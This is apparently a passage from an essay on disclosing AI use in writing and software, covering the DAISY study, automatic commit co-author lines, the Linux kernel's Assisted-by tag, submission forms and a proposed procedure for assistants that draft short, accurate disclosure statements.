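In their study of 31 authors, statements made with DAISY were more complete than those the authors wrote alone and averaged 127 characters longer, or about one extra sentence. Authors were no less comfortable with the idea of publishing them. Average comfort was 6.7 out of 10 for their own statements, 7.2 for DAISY's text and 8.0 for DAISY's text after editing, though these differences could be due to chance. Fifteen authors preferred the edited version, nine preferred their own, and seven preferred the unedited text, which one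 author said sounded like a robot.

One author's two statements show why a list of activities helps. Without DAISY, the author wrote that ChatGPT had assisted with grammar. With it, the author also reported that ChatGPT had drafted or rewritten text in a few places and helped with several figures or tables. But the author also changed the named version from GPT-4o to ChatGPT 5.2, the example printed in the form. The author may have corrected a mistake or copied the example, so a more complete statement isn't necessarily more accurate.

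The study measured the quality of statements, not whether more people would disclose. Getting people to disclose at all may be the bigger problem. While designing DAISY, the team checked 100 recent papers and found only two with a disclosure statement, one of which was a statement that the authors had used no AI.

Several authors said they would rather have their usual chatbot write the statement. Ahmetoglu and colleagues warn that a language model has no independent record of how an author used AI across a whole project. This is a good objection to asking for a disclosure statement in a new chat, but it applies less when the assistant drafts the statement in the conversation where it did the work, as long as the statement describes only that conversation.

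For the history essay, the assistant could write, "I used an AI assistant to write a full draft of this essay from a one-sentence request. I then..." and let the student finish, because only the student knows what happened to the draft afterwards. Since a detailed disclosure may reduce trust more than a short one, the assistant should offer a brief version and add detail if the rule requires it. It should not describe drafting a whole essay as "help with grammar".

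Fang and colleagues propose two tools for publishing platforms. One is a pop-up that appears when a writer tries to share a text without a disclosure statement. It describes disclosing AI use as "a good way to show that you value transparency and honesty". The other tracks how the writer used AI and drafts an editable statement from the four facts in their survey. This tool puts an asterisk on the question of who steered the writing and makes the question about effort optional. Fang and colleagues have not tested either tool.

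The pop-up's wording is based on the study's finding that people who value transparency and honesty are more likely to think disclosure necessary. But participants answered the questions about their values after judging a scenario, so their judgments could have influenced their answers. Even if the link is real, mentioning honesty may not change what anyone does. The wording also resembles a moral appeal, which users may resent. The drafted statement seems more promising because it saves writers some work, whatever their values.

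### Marks that software adds by itself

Some programming tools disclose AI use automatically. Programmers save their work in steps called commits, each with a short message. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, adds a line naming Claude as a co-author to every commit it produces. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports 7,786,771 commits with this line, by 185,517 people, over 13 months.

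Those people disclosed AI use without having to do anything. According to the personal blog VelvetShark, the line is on by default and one setting turns it off. The researchers could count only the commits that kept it, so we don't know how many users remove it. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) also suggests that defaults matter. In 13,617 commits that mentioned AI, the choice of tool was the strongest predictor of whether the programmer credited it explicitly. That may be partly because different kinds of programmers choose different tools.

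Automatic marks are much less useful when people copy text from a chat window. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) examined student projects from three cohorts of a university prototyping course and found no co-author lines added by AI tools. When students disclosed AI use, they did so in their own words. An essay pasted into a word processor would also have no automatic mark.

Software can also credit AI for work it didn't do. In March 2026, Microsoft added a feature to its code editor, VS Code, that could add a line to commits naming its Copilot assistant as a co-author. It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot* reports that the feature was off by default until a change in April, and that the line then appeared even on commits written without Copilot. After complaints, Microsoft reversed the change in version 1.119, according to TechRadar's *That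 is unacceptable in a professional development workflow*. A programmer whose manager distrusts AI could lose that manager's trust because of a false co-author line.

Some projects prohibit these marks. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) is a census of the instruction files that projects write for AI tools. Among projects with rules on commit messages, 7.4% prohibited crediting AI there and 3.5% required it. For pull requests (proposals to change a project), about 6% required disclosure and 1.9% prohibited it. A tool that marks every commit would break some projects' rules, so it should check for instructions first.

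### The Linux kernel's tag

In the documentation for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, *AI Coding Assistants* says that contributions made with AI help should include the line "Assisted-by: LLM", where LLM stands for large language model. AI tools must not add the "Signed-off-by" line, which a person uses to certify that they can legally contribute the code. The project's introductory file directs AI tools to these instructions.

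Even so, compliance seems poor. Jonathan Corbet (2026), a kernel developer, wrote on the project's mailing list in July that 706 commits, about 5% of those in the first test version of release 7.2, had the tag. Nobody knows how many should have had it. He thought that "a rule that everybody ignores is less than useful", so the project should either enforce this one seriously or drop it.

Christian Brauner (2026) would have preferred to drop it. He complained that most people outside the core group don't disclose AI use, and that the tag, which then named the model, gave AI companies free advertising. Another developer, Jeff Layton, proposed removing the requirement because it wasn't clear why the project wanted the information. Laurent Pinchart (2026) pointed out that a separate kernel document would still ask contributors to disclose AI use.

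Reviewers in the same discussion did say the information helped them decide how to review a contribution and how urgently. They needed to know about the AI when the contribution arrived, but one of them didn't need a permanent tag for that. Corbet put forward Brauner's simpler version later in July, noting that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before accepting contributions. The documentation now uses that version, which omits the model's name.

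In reply, Konstantin Ryabitsev showed that an AI tool can easily learn to add what it did, such as "design, codegen, tests". This is probably more useful to a reviewer than the model's name. A chatbot could supply the same kind of detail for an essay.

Contributors still have a reason to leave the tag out. According to TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked*, maintainers may give tool-assisted work lower priority or reject it without a detailed review. An AI tool can add an accurate tag, but the contributor can delete it before sending the work.

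### Keeping a log

A writing tool could also record AI use as it happens. Fang and colleagues cite HaLLMark, a system by Hoque and colleagues that uses interactive visualizations to help writers track and disclose their use of language models. Some academics who helped design DAISY suggested logging AI use, then comparing the log with the final manuscript and drafting a disclosure statement from it.

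A log would help writers who can't remember months later which sentences were theirs. But it could expose private work to supervisors or publishers, and one participant in the DAISY sessions wanted disclosure to remain a "trust space". The log should therefore belong to the writer, who can decide what to pass on. A chat history is already a basic log. If the assistant drafts a disclosure statement when it finishes the work, the user has something short to save, and nobody else has to read the conversation.

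### The assistant and the submission form

Authors use a journal's submission form or a university's course platform when they have to make a claim about their work. The people who set up these systems know the rule, but the systems record only what authors choose to report.

| | AI assistant | Submission form or course platform |
|---|---|---|
| Can it state the exact rule? | Rarely | Usually |
| Does it have a record of what the AI did? | Yes, for its own conversations | No |
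| Can it reach people before they do the work? | Often | Only if the institution shows it to them early |
| Can it reach people as they submit? | Rarely | Yes |

Some evidence suggests that asking for disclosure at submission helps. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) counted disclosures in pull requests made in 2026. All eight of the mainstream scientific projects it examined request disclosure, and their median disclosure rate was 4.56%. Only three of the 11 quantum computing projects do, and their median was 0.43%. However, contributors to the mainstream projects may simply use more AI. One person can also distort a project's figures, as in one project where a single maintainer made 1,107 of the 1,145 commits that disclosed AI.

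Open-source projects also show how specific a disclosure request can be. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) describes PicoClaw, which requires contributors to say whether their code is fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated or mostly human-written. This is easy to answer because contributors don't have to decide whether their AI use was serious enough to mention.

Students can give incomplete answers on a disclosure form even when there is a penalty for not reporting AI use. At Louisiana State University, Garcia Ramos explained her AI form in the syllabus and in person, and gave zero for an assignment if she discovered unreported AI use. Sixty of 238 students in her general chemistry course completed the form, as did three of 16 in an honors course. She doesn't report how many others used AI, so these figures aren't compliance rates. She asked for every prompt exactly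 as typed, but some students wrote only "Questions 1–4". Of the forms she analysed, 94% omitted the tool's version, though students were asked for it only if they knew it.

The assistant could have given these students both answers, since it has the prompts and its developer knows the version. It is probably best for the assistant to draft a factual statement and the student to paste it into the course's form, because neither the assistant nor the form has all the necessary information alone.

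Sometimes only the writing tool can give the reminder in time. In Macmillan Learning's *Some Thoughts on AI Tools and Disclosure*, a writing teacher describes a multilingual student who was deliberately avoiding AI but had used Microsoft Word's rewrite feature without knowing it was an AI tool. If a form had asked "Did you use AI?", the student would have honestly but wrongly answered "no". A label on the rewrite button could have prevented this. The teacher now has every student list all the tools and people that helped, from spell-checkers to classmates, and provides model sentences. Students don't have to work out what counts as AI, and nobody has to feel accused, because everyone writes the same kind of statement.

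### A procedure for the assistant

For a general assistant that doesn't know the user's rule, the following steps seem reasonable.

1. **Look for a rule that is already available.** If a project file, a course platform or the user supplies one, the assistant should apply it instead of giving a general reminder. This is a judgement, but the opposite instructions that software projects give their AI tools are good evidence that one default can't suit everyone.
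2. **Help in full, without asking for permission first.** This is mostly a judgement about fairness to users who have permission, supported by the fact that the assistant can't check their answers. It applies when the user hasn't revealed a ban.
3. **Remind users who mention a course, journal, employer or similar destination, once the AI has a substantial part in the work.** Publishers' policies support the exemption for light editing. The rest is a judgement based on invented numbers, which a company could replace with real ones from its own users.
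4. **Give the reminder as early as possible.** If the user starts with a plan, it belongs with the plan. This is a judgement, since the research on exams doesn't settle when a reminder works best and nobody has tested the timing of one from a chatbot.
5. **Say that the rules may ban AI, limit it or require disclosure, and describe what the AI did.** There is good evidence that people forget or underestimate AI's part in their work. Whether a description from the assistant corrects this is untested.
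6. **Offer to draft a short, accurate statement.** This has the most direct evidence, from DAISY, but only for the quality of academics' statements. The assistant should leave space for what the user did and mention that it can't account for other tools.
7. **Remind once per piece of work.** The assistant should repeat the reminder only if its role grows a lot or the user is about to submit after a long gap, and should stop if the user asks. This is a judgement based on what psychologists know about habituation.

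For the history essay, the assistant would put this above the full text: "Your module may ban AI, limit it or require you to declare it, so I'd check its rules before using this. I wrote the whole draft from your one-sentence request and can help you write a short statement saying so."
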